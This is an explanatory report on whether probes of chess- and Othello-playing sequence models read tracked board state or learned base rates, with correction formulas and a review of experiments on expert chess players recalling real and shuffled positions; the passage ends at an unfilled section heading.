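# Telling learned priors apart from tracked state when probing a model's internal picture of the world

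## Two ways a probe can read the right board

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen fact from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what a network has computed about its input, and they often test them on board games, where anyone can check the answer. Suppose a network's only input is the written moves of chess games. Twenty moves into a game between two people, the probe for the square g1 outputs "white king", and there is a white king on g1.

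Perhaps White castled on move eight, and the network's internal activity has reflected the king's new square ever since. World Chess' *Chess Castling* explains that castling is the only move that shifts two pieces at once, with the king moving two squares towards a rook and the rook landing on the king's other side. When White castles kingside, the king goes from e1 to g1 and the rook from h1 to f1.

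The probe may instead have learned that white kings tend to be on g1 by move 20. *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* (Olson, 2014) charted over 650,000 tournament games and found that about 80% of players now castle kingside and about 8% castle queenside. A separate count of 2.2 million games on the site cur.at also put kingside castling at about 80%. Some of those players castle after move 20, and some kings move off g1 before then, so the share of white kings on g1 at move 20 is lower. Still, a probe that output "white king" for g1 at move 20 in every game would be right very often.

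The correct answer on g1 is consistent with both explanations. Positions where the learned prior gives the wrong answer might separate them, such as positions from games where White castled on the other side or never castled, positions reached by random moves, and positions that the rules could never produce. But a probe's accuracy on these positions may not be enough to tell the two explanations apart. That depends on exactly what the network receives as input and what the probe learns.

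### What the network receives and what the probe reads

A sequence model learns to predict the next symbol in a list. Language models do this with text. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) does it with chess games, in a notation that gives each move's starting and ending squares but doesn't name the piece. For example, f1b5 moves whatever piece is on f1 to b5. To continue such a list with a legal move, a person would need to work out whose turn it is, where all the pieces are and which of them can go where. The network learns from a large number of games, as training adjusts its weights to make the actual next symbol more probable. It isn't given the rules or a picture of the board.

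Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, in ordinary chess notation and one character at a time. In that notation kingside castling is "O-O" for both players. The three characters name no square at all, so the text alone never puts a king on g1. Something has to supply the rule that O-O, on White's turn, means g1 for the king and f1 for the rook. (Or something has to supply the habit, which gives the same answer.)

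While the network processes a symbol, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its activations. Karvonen's networks have 512 of them per layer. Nobody assigned these numbers a meaning, and a probe is an attempt to find one. For each of the 64 squares, Karvonen's probe multiplies the 512 activations by a table of weights with 512 rows and 13 columns. The result is 13 scores: one for an empty square and one for each of the twelve kinds of piece, six white and six black. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

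P = softmax(A · W)

where A is the list of activations and W the table of weights. To train the probe, the experimenter replays real games, computes the true board with an ordinary chess program, and adjusts W until the highest probability falls on the right content as often as possible. The network itself stays frozen throughout. Karvonen fitted the probes on 10,000 games and scored them on 10,000 others, none of which had been in the network's own training data. The score is the share of squares that the probe gets right, and the best probe reached 99.6%.

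Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a probe's score depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each. Knowledge of what boards usually look like could therefore be in either the network or the probe. The network may have learned it from millions of games, because it helps predict the next move. But the probe also trains on thousands of human games, with the true boards as labels, and it could learn that white kings tend to be on g1 even from activations that carried little more than how far the game had gone. Belinkov also cautions that a probe can find information in the activations that the network doesn't use for its predictions.

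It is also somewhat odd to ask whether a network represents "the board" when it has never seen one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that in Othello, a fixed update rule turns any sequence of moves into exactly one board configuration at each step. Experimenters compute the board from the moves, then look for something in the activations that matches it.

"Board state" here means what stands on every square at a given moment and, in chess, some further facts about the game. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) breaks a chess position into 75 labels, of which 64 give the contents of the squares. The other 11 record the side to move, which castling rights remain, whether a special pawn capture called en passant is available, and two move counters. Suppose White's king steps from e1 to e2 and later steps back. Every piece may stand where it stood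 before, but White can no longer castle, because castling requires that neither the king nor the rook has moved. You can tell this from the list of moves but not from a photograph of the position.

### The rules that matter

Othello is the simpler game, and most of the early probing work used it. Two players share an 8×8 board that starts with four discs on the centre squares, two black and two white, each pair on a diagonal. Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of enemy discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs, and the enemy discs in that line flip to the player's colour. One move can capture along several lines, and a player with a legal move may not pass (*OLIVAW*, 2021). When neither side can move, the player with more discs wins. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) lists three conditions for a legal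 move: the square must be empty, the disc must flank an enemy line, and it must be that player's turn.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Othello network Othello-GPT, uses letters for rows and numbers for columns. In this notation, D5, for example, starts the game with a white disc. If Black opens on C5, the disc on D5 lies between C5 and the black disc on E5, so it flips to black. White can then legally reply on C4, C6 or E6, but only C6 flips D5 back to white.

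In chess, each kind of piece moves in its own way and captures by landing on an enemy piece. A pawn only moves forward, and it becomes another piece when it reaches the far side. No move may leave the mover's own king under attack. The important difference from Othello is how much of the board each move changes. An ordinary chess move changes two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it enters, and castling changes four. An Othello move fills one square for good but can also recolour discs far across the board. A disc may change colour many times before the game ends, so knowing who played on a square is not enough to know the disc's current colour.

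### Habit, tracking and unusual positions

The *prior*, or base rate, of a square is how often it holds each possible content at a given point in the training games, regardless of the moves in the present game. Black has four possible opening moves, two of which (C5 and D6) flip D5 to black, while the other two leave it white. After either flip, one of White's three replies flips it back. If both players choose at random, D5 is therefore white after two moves with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3, black with probability 1/3, and never empty. The high frequency of white kings on g1 at move 20 in chess is also a prior.

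Priors change as a game goes on. *Bad Crypto* (2024), a critique of a cipher built on chess games, counted where the pieces stood at the end of 100,000 games between strong Lichess players. The white king's most common final square was still g1, but only 22.28% of games ended with the king there. Priors also depend on which games are counted. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) maps where black pawns and knights stand across 35,909 games that began with the same opening variation, and notes that piece placement generally depends strongly on the opening. Using such a map requires knowing the current game's first moves, so the map falls slightly outside the prior as defined here.

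The prior is also narrower than the "surface statistics" that Li and colleagues, among others, contrast with an internal model of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, asks whether Othello-GPT exploits superficial statistics or continuously maintains a representation of the board. Superficial statistics could include any correlation between particular moves and particular squares, while the prior is only the part that remains when the moves are hidden.

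*State tracking* means computing the present board from the moves actually made, by any internal method. After the Othello moves C5 and C4, a tracker computes that D5 is black, because the first move flipped that disc and the second flipped a different one. After White castles kingside (O-O) in chess, a tracker computes that there is a king on g1 and a rook on f1. A person would update the board move by move, but a network could reach the same answer another way and still count as tracking.

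A base-rate guesser knows the move number and the statistics of past games but ignores the moves of this one. After two random moves, it answers "white" for D5 and is right in two games out of three. After C5 and C4 the guess is wrong, and D5 is then an *atypical square*, meaning that its true content differs from its most common content at that point in a game. In chess, if White castled queenside and the king is still on c1 at move 20, c1 is atypical because it holds a king that is usually elsewhere, and g1 is atypical because the king that is usually there is missing.

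A position can be new even when most of its squares hold what they usually hold. Karvonen checked 100 of the network's own games and found that by the tenth turn none of them matched any game in the training data. A correct board in a new game is still not enough to show tracking, because the base-rate guesser does well on the typical squares.

*Random legal play* produces many atypical squares. Each move is drawn at random from the legal ones, so the positions obey the rules but look unlike those in human games. In chess, White's king may be in the middle of the board by move 20 with half of White's pawns still on their starting squares. In Othello, the players take or give up corners without a plan. Walker and Lyons use random chess games to test models trained on human ones. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on human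 championship games. For the version trained on random games, random play is typical and a championship game is unusual. Whether a square is atypical therefore depends on which games it is compared with, and the network's training games may differ from the probe's.

A *rule-forbidden board* is one that no sequence of legal moves can produce. An Othello board with an empty centre square is an example, because the four centre squares start full and discs never leave the board (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*). Chess examples include a board with a white pawn on the first rank and a board with no black king. An experimenter can't reach these boards by feeding the network a legal game. One way to reach them is to intervene, which means changing the activations during a run and checking whether the predicted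 moves follow the change.

A network can combine learned priors with tracking. It might track the last few moves well and fall back on base rates for squares that no move has touched in a while, or use the prior only to settle doubtful cases. Using a prior is reasonable when information is incomplete. Problems arise when someone takes a high probe score as evidence of tracking and relies on it.

### Why the difference matters

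A table of past games is enough to show where white kings usually stand at move 20. The reason to probe a network's internal picture is to learn about the present case, especially when something unusual has happened. A reading based on what usually happens goes wrong in those cases, and its average score barely shows the errors because they are a small part of the average. Walker and Lyons say of their own benchmark that strong results on human games may reflect "memorised openings, common tactical motifs, or likely piece configurations".

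Something similar happens outside board games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained sequence models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and their internal states appeared to encode the taxi's location. But the street map reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets, and the models' route planning broke down when detours were added. A model can therefore succeed on familiar routes, with a location that seems readable from its internal states, and still fail when the route changes. This doesn't prove that the models were guessing from base rates, since a model could roughly track each ride and still have a bad map.

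Psychologists have asked a similar question about people. After seeing a position for a few seconds, a chess master can often set up most of it again, but it is not obvious how much the master remembers and how much they reconstruct from knowing how pieces usually stand. For decades, experimenters have tried to separate the two by showing players real, distorted and random positions.

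## What knowledge of base rates alone would score

The number of squares on a board that someone could fill in correctly from habit alone depends on what they know, so it helps to start with a guesser that knows almost nothing and add knowledge one step at a time.

### A ladder of guessers

The simplest guesser gives one answer for every square, whatever the game. In chess the best single answer is "empty". At the start 32 of the 64 squares are empty, which makes a score of 50%, and after ten captures the score is 42 out of 64, or 66%. In Othello the best constant answer gets 46%, according to Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, who used boards from random points in games of random legal play. (An Othello board starts with 60 empty squares and loses one per move, so over a whole game a little under half of it is empty on average.)

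A better guesser knows the most common content of each square but not the move number, so it must give the same answer for a square throughout the game. The white king starts every game on e1 and has usually left by move 20, so this guesser is wrong about e1 either early or late. If it also knows the move number, it can change its answers during the game, which makes it the base-rate guesser defined earlier. For Othello, Garg reports a score of 62% for this guesser. Nanda and colleagues had previously found 61.8% by counting the most likely colour for each square and move in 60,000 games.

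About 38% of Othello squares are therefore atypical. Such squares are probably much rarer in chess, at least early in the game, when many pieces have not yet moved.

Any further knowledge given to the guesser comes from the present game, so its score is no longer a pure base rate. The guesser might know the opening. Certain first moves make White much more likely to castle queenside, so the guesser can then expect a king on c1. It might also see what stands on the neighbouring squares. If there is a white rook on f1 and three white pawns in front of g1, the king is very likely on g1. This guesser sees most of the answer, but the comparison is useful because a network could track some squares and fill in the rest from what usually goes together. The guesser's score shows how accurate that filling in could be.

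For Othello, Garg also scores guessers that use information about past moves. One uses whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there, and how far the square is from the latest move. It gets 66% of squares right. Another also uses whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago. In effect, it predicts the board as it would be if discs never flipped, and it gets 80% right.

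### The correction for guessing

Suppose a reader tracks a share *t* of the squares and is always right about those. For the remaining squares it guesses, and its guesses are right at the base rate *b*. Its accuracy *a* is then

a = t + (1 − t) × b

and solving for *t* gives

tracked share = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

In an example with 1,000 squares, 950 are typical and 50 are not. The pure guesser is right on all the typical squares and none of the others, so it scores 95% overall, 100% on typical squares and 0% on atypical ones. A reader that tracks 60% of squares and guesses the most common content for the rest is also right on all 950 typical squares, because it tracks 570 and guesses the other 380 correctly. It tracks 30 of the 50 atypical squares and gets the other 20 wrong, so it scores 98% overall, 100% on typical squares and 60% on atypical ones. The correction recovers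 the tracked share from the overall score, since (98 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 60%.

The accuracy on atypical squares is also 60%, because the guesser gets all of these squares wrong and the figure needs no correction for guessing. If the two figures disagree in a real experiment, one of the formula's assumptions has failed.

The formula assumes that the reader is never wrong about a square it tracks, that it guesses the other squares as the guesser does, and that it tracks typical and atypical squares at the same rate. The last assumption is the easiest to break. A reader that tracked only the 50 atypical squares and guessed the rest would score 100%, and the formula would give a tracked share of 100% instead of the true 5%. If it instead tracked all 950 typical squares and guessed the rest, it would score 95%, and the formula would give a tracked share of zero.

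Garg uses a more general version, in which the 1 in the denominator becomes a ceiling, the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board, and the same goes for a chess game recorded from the first move. Garg also trained a nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT to label each square black, white or empty, and it got 89% of squares right. (It had less training data than earlier probes, so this is on the low side.) How much of that counts as tracking depends on which guesser one subtracts:

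| What the guesser knows | Guesser's score | Probe's tracked share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the commonest answer | 46% | 80% |
| The square and the move number | 62% | 72% |
| Also the last four moves near the square | 66% | 68% |
| Also who played on the square, and when | 80% | 45% |

The 45% in the bottom row is roughly the credit left for working out the flips. Knowing who played where already takes some tracking, so 45% is not the only valid figure.

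The correction becomes unreliable when the base rate is close to 100%. In the worked example, estimating the base rate at 94% instead of 95% would give a tracked share of 67%, and estimating it at 96% would give 50%. Garg had this problem with probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a language model's activations. A guesser given only the wording of the conversation scored between 92% and 98%, and the probes' corrected scores ranged from 0.27 down to −1.17. Garg compared the raw scores instead.

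Karvonen's 99.6% accuracy for a chess network is hard to interpret for the same reason. The tracked share would be 98% if the base rate were 80%, 92% if it were 95%, and 60% if it were 99%.

### From squares to whole boards

A score per square also makes a reader look better than it would to someone who needed the whole position. With 99.6% of squares right, there is about a quarter of a wrong square per board. If errors fall independently, the chance that all 64 squares are right is

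0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

so almost one board in four contains a mistake. The true figure depends on how the errors bunch. If no board had more than one, 74% of boards would be perfect. If the errors came 64 at a time, 99.6% would be.

Both patterns turn up in programs that read chess positions from images, where the same arithmetic applies even though the programs are not probes. *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN* (Govind and Arandjelović, 2026) describes a system that gets 99.57% of squares and 76.61% of boards right, close to the 75.9% of boards that independent errors would give. The paper also lists an error rate of 0.23% per square for an older system, Chesscog. At that rate, independent errors would leave 86% of boards perfect, but Chesscog reached 93.86%. At most one square was wrong on 99.71% of its boards, so the other 0.29% must have averaged about 30 wrong squares each for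 the totals to add up.

Scoring whole boards separates the two imaginary readers much better than scoring single squares. If errors were independent, the pure guesser, who gets 95% of squares right, would get about 4% of boards entirely right, and the reader who gets 98% of squares right would get 27%. These numbers are only rough, because the guesser's errors in chess would cluster: one unusual castling move would make several squares wrong at once.

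Walker and Lyons use a strict score of this kind as their main measure. A position fails if any of its 75 labels is wrong. The drawback is that a position with one misplaced pawn scores the same as one that is wrong everywhere.

### Information beyond the base rate

Accuracy records only a probe's top answer. A probe that gives the right content a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%. A finer measure looks at the probability itself. For each square, take the probability that the reader gave to the true content and calculate −log₂ of it, which is 0 for a probability of 1 and grows as the probability falls. The average over many squares is the reader's uncertainty in bits. If a square holds its usual content 95% of the time and one other content 5% of the time, a guesser that knows these rates has an uncertainty of

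0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.286 bits

The interesting quantity is how far this falls when the reader also gets the network's activations.

The list of moves already determines the board, so a reader with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty left, and the activations could add nothing. In classical information theory, processing can't increase the information a message carries. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted coded messages. In principle the messages contain the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them until another person decrypts them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a chosen family of readers. Uncertainty is the lowest average prediction loss that any reader in the family can reach, and usable information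 is how much that uncertainty drops when the reader is given the message. If the family consists of simple probes, the question is whether the network has put the board into a form that a simple probe can read.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended this to information beyond a baseline. For a board it becomes

information beyond the base rate = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, A)

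where Y is the content of the square, B is what the base-rate guesser knows, A is the activations, and H is the lowest uncertainty that a probe of the chosen kind can reach. In practice the experimenter trains two probes. One gets B with zeros in place of the activations, and the other gets B and the activations together. The difference between their scores is the activations' contribution.

Both probes need to get B. The more common method was to train one probe on the activations alone and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt and colleagues use grammar to show how this can go wrong. A network might represent a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word. Such words are a minority, so a probe on the activations would do worse than a list of usual answers, and the difference would be negative. The same could happen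 with a chess network that recorded only the exceptions, such as a king that had castled queenside, even though it would hold exactly the information that a guesser using base rates lacks.

Garg ran both methods on Othello-GPT with linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations. The baseline was the guesser that knows who played where. When the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", using the activations as well changed accuracy by −0.1 percentage points. When they were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, it raised accuracy from 81% to 99%. The network and the moves were the same in both cases, though Garg read a different layer for each set of labels. A result near zero therefore applies only to a particular kind of probe and set of labels, and the activations may still encode the board in another form.

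### Why a good tracker should also use the prior

So far we have assumed that a square's content is either known or guessed. Real tracking may be noisier, and a noisy tracker can also improve its accuracy by using base rates.

Suppose that at some point in a chess game White's queenside rook is still on a1 in 95% of games, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that a certain pattern in the activations appears in 90% of the games where the rook has left and in 10% of those where it hasn't. When the pattern appears, it is evidence of 9 to 1 that the rook has left. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies the two, the odds are now 19 to 9 that the rook is on a1:

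19 / (19 + 9) ≈ 68%

The best guess is still "on a1". If the pattern is absent, the odds in favour of a1 rise to 171 to 1. So "on a1" is the best answer in every game. A probe that always gives it scores 95% overall, 100% on typical cases and 0% on atypical ones. These scores are the same as the pure guesser's, so the correction for guessing gives a tracked share of zero.

The activations still carry information about the rook. When the pattern is present, the probability that the rook has left rises from 5% to 32%, and when it is absent, the probability falls to 0.6%. Averaged over all games, the pattern removes about 0.115 of the 0.286 bits of uncertainty, or 40%. A reader that ignored the prior and followed only the pattern would be right on 90% of the atypical cases but also on only 90% of the typical ones, so it would score lower overall than the guesser.

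Errors on atypical squares therefore don't prove that tracking is absent. Correct answers there are better evidence of tracking, because guessing from base rates can't produce them. An experimenter can also train the probe on equal numbers of games with the rook on a1 and off it, so that the training labels don't bias the probe toward a1. But this doesn't remove a prior that the network has already mixed into its activations.

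Human memory seems to work in a similar way. In a 1991 paper in *Psychological Review*, Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan had people report the location of a dot in a circle. People mentally divided the circle into quarters and placed the dot too close to a central point in its quarter. The usual explanation is a weighted average:

recalled location = w × typical location + (1 − w) × remembered location

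The weight *w* is larger when the memory is less certain. Sampaio and Wang (2018) mention another explanation, in which people don't average but rule out any remembered location that would fall outside the quarter. This would also shift answers inwards, so we can't tell from the bias alone how the prior affects them.

People can also use different priors depending on what they know. *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory* describes an experiment by Hemmer and Steyvers (2009) on the remembered size of fruit and vegetables. Recall leaned towards an item's usual size if the item was familiar, and towards the usual size of the whole category if it was unfamiliar. This is a bit like switching between guessers that use more or less specific base rates. Using a prior is sensible because, as *Optimal forgetting* notes, combining it with a noisy memory by Bayes' rule reduces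 the noise.

### Games that differ in one move

If people do average, they should give different answers for two dots at different places in the same quarter, with both answers too close to the centre. Someone who remembered only the quarter would put both dots in the same place. A difference between the answers therefore shows that the person remembered more than the quarter, even when both answers are wrong.

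The same idea works for board games. Two games can have the same length and differ in only one move, chosen so that it changes the square in question. The base-rate guesser gives the same answer in both games, so it can't be right in both.

In the Othello opening used earlier (with rows lettered from the bottom of the board upwards, so that D5 starts white), Black's C5 turns D5 black. D5 stays black in a game where White replies C4, but turns white in a game where White replies C6. Every guesser in the table above has to treat D5 the same way in both games, because the move number is the same, nobody has played on D5 (it was full from the start), and C4 and C6 both touch it at a corner. A probe that gets D5 right in both games has therefore used information that none of these guessers has.

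Pairs also help when a probe's top answer doesn't change. In the rook example, if the pattern appears in the game where the rook left and not in the one where it stayed, the odds that it has left are 9 to 19 in the first game and 1 to 171 in the second, which differ by a factor of 81. If the prior odds that it has left were 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 19, the results would be 1 to 11 and 1 to 891, but the factor would still be 81 because the prior cancels out. A noisy pattern will sometimes be missing when it should be there, so the comparison needs many pairs.

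Nanda and colleagues used a related method to find which parts of Othello-GPT record that someone has played on a square. They took 4,569 partial games containing a particular move, replaced that move with another while keeping each game legal, and compared the probability that the square was empty.

The two games in a pair share a base rate, but they don't necessarily share every finer prior. If White castles in one chess game and makes a strange king move in the other, a network trained on human games may then predict different pieces on many squares. The written move can also reveal the answer. When a rook leaves a1 and the text reads a1b1, a probe could detect the mention of a1 even if the network doesn't track the board. The Othello pair avoids this second problem because its moves, C4 and C6, don't mention D5.

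## Expert recall of real and shuffled chess positions

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study of how chess players choose their moves. As Chase and Simon (1973) recount in *Perception in Chess*, he found that masters could reconstruct much more of a board than weaker players after seeing it for a few seconds, although there were no large differences in how many moves the two groups considered or how far ahead they looked. The recall score has the same weakness as a probe's score on ordinary games, because a player could get many pieces right just by knowing where pieces usually stand.

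### The recall experiment and its control

Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, describes de Groot's procedure. The experimenter sets up a position from a master game that the player doesn't know, shows it for 2 to 15 seconds, and takes it away. The player then rebuilds it on another board, and the score is the share of pieces placed on the right squares. De Groot's grandmaster got 93% right after seeing the position for 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, about as strong as a good club player, barely got 50%.

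De Groot later pointed out that someone could get more than 44% right by setting up the average position from master games, which is the human equivalent of a base-rate guesser. With a base rate of 44%, the previous section's correction for guessing would put the grandmaster's tracked share at about 88% and the weakest player's at about 11%. But the correction assumes that people guess whenever they don't remember, whereas they actually leave squares empty when they are unsure. A beginner whom Chase and Simon tested got only 18% of pieces right, far below what the average position would have scored. Another control is therefore needed.

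Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, trace the idea of shuffling the pieces as a control to an unpublished Dutch study by Lemmens and Jongman, which Jongman mentioned in a footnote to his 1968 thesis. Chase and Simon were the first to report results in detail. They took real positions and put the same pieces back on random squares, which kept the usual number and kinds of pieces but removed the usual patterns in where they stood.

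The three players were a master, a class A player (the level of de Groot's weakest player) and a beginner. In the memory test, each saw five real positions from around move 21, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and two shuffled versions of such positions. They also saw five real and two shuffled endgame positions. They viewed each position for five seconds, then had as long as they liked to rebuild it.

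On the real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player 8 and the beginner 4. On the shuffled boards, all three did worse than the beginner had done on the real ones, and the stronger players had no advantage.

### Stored patterns

The master remembered no more of the shuffled boards than weaker players did, so Chase and Simon concluded that his short-term memory was as limited as anyone else's and that his advantage came from patterns he had already learned. They called these patterns *chunks*. Each chunk is a familiar group of pieces on particular squares, which an expert stores in long-term memory as one unit. Someone who can hold about five units in mind for a few seconds can remember five single pieces, or five chunks of four or five pieces each, which is most of a middle-game board. A shuffled board contains very few familiar groups, so the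 master has to remember it almost piece by piece.

To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed when each piece was placed and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were pawn chains, castled kings with their surroundings, or clusters of pieces of one colour. A white king on g1 behind its pawns, the example from the start of this report, is a typical chunk.

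A master who recognises a chunk has seen the king and the pawns, and the chunk is a short way of remembering them. A player who saw only some of those pieces could guess the rest from habit and produce the same board. Chase and Simon saw signs of such guessing. Late in a reconstruction, players often paused, placed pieces one at a time and made more mistakes, as if they were working out where the pieces ought to be. The master did this more than the other two players, so his 16 pieces probably include some that he inferred.

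Recognising the specific game helped the master only slightly. In a further test with nine positions from master games, he recognised four of the games within a second. He got 83% of pieces right in those four and 79% in the other five.

### The advantage that remains on shuffled boards

Textbooks later reported, on thin evidence, that experts lose their advantage when the material is random. Chase and Simon had tested one master on two shuffled middle-game boards. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, add that the master was out of practice and recalled less than other masters in similar tests.

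In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected every experiment they could find in which players of different strengths saw random boards for ten seconds or less. They required an average of at least 20 pieces per board and a truly random arrangement. Thirteen experiments qualified, and in 12 of them the strongest group placed more pieces correctly than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's, in which the master did worse than the beginner. If skill made no difference, each experiment would be like a coin toss, and the probability of at least 12 results out of 13 in favour of the strongest group would be

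(13 + 1) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.0017

Stronger chess players have only a small advantage in recalling random positions. Under the Elo rating system, class A players are rated from 1800 to 2000, experts from 2000 to 2200, and masters 2200 or above. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece from a random position and about five more from a real game.

Most of the experiments had too few players to detect a difference of one piece. In a 25-player experiment described below, scores on shuffled boards had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 pieces among players of the same class, going by the published analysis. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 32 players in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one piece at the usual 5% threshold. Eight of the 13 experiments had 12 players or fewer in total. The largest had 40, and it was one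 of only two that found a significant difference on random boards. Readers took the nonsignificant results of the other 11 to mean that there was no difference.

The coin-toss calculation has its own weaknesses. It gives a study of three players as much weight as a study of 40, and it treats the experiments as independent, although Saariluoma ran seven of them and Gobet and Simon ran three. But other researchers have accepted the correction. Reingold et al. (2001) describe the expert advantage on random boards as "very small but reliable". Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, still found it among 36 players when both the pieces and their locations were chosen at random.

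### Comparing the two kinds of board

If masters keep a small advantage on shuffled boards, they may have somewhat better memories in general. Comparing this advantage with their advantage on real boards shows how much of the latter a better memory could explain.

The 25-player experiment comes from *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996). Five masters, 11 experts and nine class A players saw real and shuffled positions on a computer screen for five seconds each. The table gives the average number of pieces per board that they left out, placed wrongly and placed correctly. The last column is 25, the average number of pieces on a board, minus the pieces left out or placed wrongly.

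| Board | Players | Left out | Wrongly placed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Masters | 2.0 | 3.9 | 19.1 |
| Real | Experts | 4.3 | 7.8 | 12.9 |
| Real | Class A | 12.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| Shuffled | Masters | 19.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Shuffled | Experts | 16.1 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Shuffled | Class A | 17.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Masters recall 9.8 more pieces than class A players on real boards, but only 0.4 more on shuffled ones. Most of the lead on real boards must depend on the familiar arrangement of the pieces, since a better general memory should help on both. Both results are needed to show this. The lead on real boards alone could come from anything that makes masters better at the task, and the near tie on shuffled boards alone could just mean that the task is too hard for everyone.

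In this experiment, the effect of skill depended on the type of position, an interaction that was highly significant (p < .001). The effect of skill on shuffled boards alone was far from significant. The case for stored patterns therefore requires only that masters have a much smaller advantage on shuffled boards, not that they have none.

One objection is that a better memory might multiply scores instead of adding to them. Someone who always remembers twice as much as another player might score 18 against 9 on an easy board and 6 against 3 on a hard one, so the lead would shrink from nine pieces to three even if chess knowledge played no part. In the table, however, the ratio shrinks too. Masters placed about 2.1 times as many correct pieces as class A players on real boards, but only 1.1 times as many on shuffled ones. Gobet's averages over many experiments fit the objection better. On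 random boards, masters placed 5.5 pieces correctly and the weakest players 2.6, a ratio of about two. In Chase and Simon's study, though, the master placed four times as many as the beginner on real boards.

Some direct evidence about general memory also comes from 1927, when Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik gave top masters a set of psychological tests. The masters did better than other people only when the material involved chess.

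### Do masters guess better?

The psychologist Neil Charness suggested another explanation to Gobet and Simon: masters might guess better and more often than weaker players. A lucky guess adds as much to the number of correct pieces as a remembered piece does.

The two kinds of error in the table help test this. An *omission error* is a piece the player leaves out, and a *commission error* is a piece the player puts in the wrong place. A cautious player makes mostly omission errors. A player who guesses leaves out fewer pieces, but places some of the extra ones correctly and makes commission errors with others.

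On a real board, a guess from habit is often right and so produces no error, which means the number of commission errors understates how much a player guessed. Habit doesn't help on a shuffled board. If six of the pieces are white pawns, a white pawn placed on a random square is right about once in 11 tries, and a guessed queen is right much less often. The number of commission errors on shuffled boards is therefore close to the number of guesses, or higher, because it also includes mistakes that weren't guesses.

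Masters made 2.4 commission errors per shuffled board, experts 5.5 and class A players 3.9. Even if all the masters' errors were failed guesses at white pawns, their correct guesses would have added only about a quarter of a piece. The experts would have gained about half a piece, so guessing should have helped them more than the masters. In another of Gobet and Simon's experiments, the corresponding figures after a five-second view were 1.0, 3.1 and 3.4. The group differences were not statistically significant in either experiment, so they don't establish that masters guess less, but there is no sign that masters guess more.

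The omission errors tell the same story. Masters placed about 23 pieces on a real board and only six on a shuffled one. If they had been filling in boards from habit, they could have gone on doing so and put most of the pieces in the wrong place. Instead they mostly stopped. (Karvonen's probe for chess networks, described earlier, can't do this. It has to give an answer for every square, so a square it has no information about shows up as a guess.)

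Gobet and Simon argue that masters are unlikely to guess more accurately than weaker players on random boards, where base rates don't help. They base this on Jongman's 1968 finding that strong players were no better than weaker ones at guessing where pieces stand in real games from base rates alone. Charness and Schultetus (1999) later took commission errors into account and still found that players rated 2000 or above recalled more of the random boards than novices did.

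If strong and weak players know the base rates equally well, as Jongman's result suggests, the experts' advantage on real boards must come from knowing which pieces go together. On the ladder of guessers, a master's knowledge is closer to that of the guesser who sees the neighbouring squares than to that of the one who knows only the square and the move number. An experimenter who corrects only for the base rate of each square would therefore miss most of what a master knows from past games.

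### Where the remaining advantage comes from

Gobet and Simon's main explanation is that shuffled boards sometimes contain familiar groups of pieces (chunks) by chance, and masters recognise more of them because they know more. Computer simulations that learn chunks from real games show the same small gain. In the 25-player experiment, masters' largest chunk per board averaged 11.2 pieces on real boards, but on shuffled boards the average was about four for every class of player.

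Some of those groups of four were not familiar patterns, and players seem to have described them in other ways, such as three white pawns on a diagonal starting from a1. Masters also know the board itself better than novices do. They are better at saying whether a named square such as e4 is light or dark, and this kind of knowledge could help them organise pieces even in positions unlike any they have seen.

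More viewing time helps strong players recall shuffled positions. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon showed positions to 20 players for between one and 60 seconds. Strong players recalled shuffled boards better even after short views, but their lead was clearer after long ones. Lories (1987), in *Recall of Random and Non Random Chess Positions*, also found that strong players recalled more after a full minute. His "random" positions still followed some chess rules, such as having no pawns on the first or last rank, so they were not fully shuffled.

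### Othello and other fields

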